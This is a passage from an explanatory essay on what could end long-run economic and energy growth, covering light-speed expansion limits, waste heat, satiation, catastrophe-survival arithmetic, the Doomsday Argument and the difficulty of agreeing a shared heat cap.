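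Even with all this fuel, distance would stop exponential growth, though total energy use could keep rising for a very long time. Murphy calculates that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the output of the whole Milky Way in about 2,500 years, but the galaxy is around 100,000 light-years across. If a civilisation spread in every direction at the speed of light through evenly spaced stars, the volume it had reached after *t* years would be proportional to *t*³, and the energy within its reach would grow by a fraction 3/*t* each year. This rate would fall below 2.3% after 130 years and reach 0.3% after 1,000.

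### What else could end expansion?

*Theoretical Limits to Growth* (Goff 2025) explains that estimates of how many people the Earth can support differ widely, partly because researchers assume different limiting factors, such as plant growth or waste heat. Forecasts of how growth will end differ for much the same reason. Davidson and Hadshar name energy as the limit, Shulman names heat, and Binder thinks the biggest constraints will be political. According to Forethought's summary of his interview, Binder does not consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier.

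Smith expects growth to end because people will have everything they want. He thinks they would find it easier to change their desires than to keep producing more, and would then have no reason to expand the economy. But his prediction holds only if nearly everyone is satisfied, because even a few groups that kept growing would eventually control most of the energy.

A catastrophe could end expansion long before fuel became scarce. If the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster is *p* each year, the chance of lasting *T* years is

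(1 − p)^T.

Naudé uses this formula for nuclear war. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity faces a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of survival would fall below half after about 380 years. The sea's uranium could supply present energy use for 600,000 years. A civilisation would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 870,000 to have an even chance of lasting long enough to use it all.

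Naudé also argues that industrial civilisation has probably entered its final phase. Part of his case is the Doomsday Argument, which treats people alive today as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. From this he calculates a 50% chance that humanity will end within about 900 years. The argument is controversial because it estimates when humanity will end from our place in the order of births, without considering any particular danger. The survival formula doesn't depend on the Doomsday Argument.

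Faster growth could make catastrophe more likely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, and races to seize resources in space among the main challenges of very rapid technological progress. Space has enough sunlight that nobody would need to fight over it for a long time, but whoever collected it first could gain a great military advantage.

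Staying within the heat limit also requires countries to cooperate. A country that releases more heat keeps the benefits of the extra energy, while the warming affects everyone. Binder doubts that a ban on automated growth would hold, because any country that broke it would soon be much richer than the rest. Countries would have the same incentive to break a shared cap on heat. At 2.3% growth, governments would have more than a century to negotiate a cap, but if energy use doubled every year, they would have less than six years.
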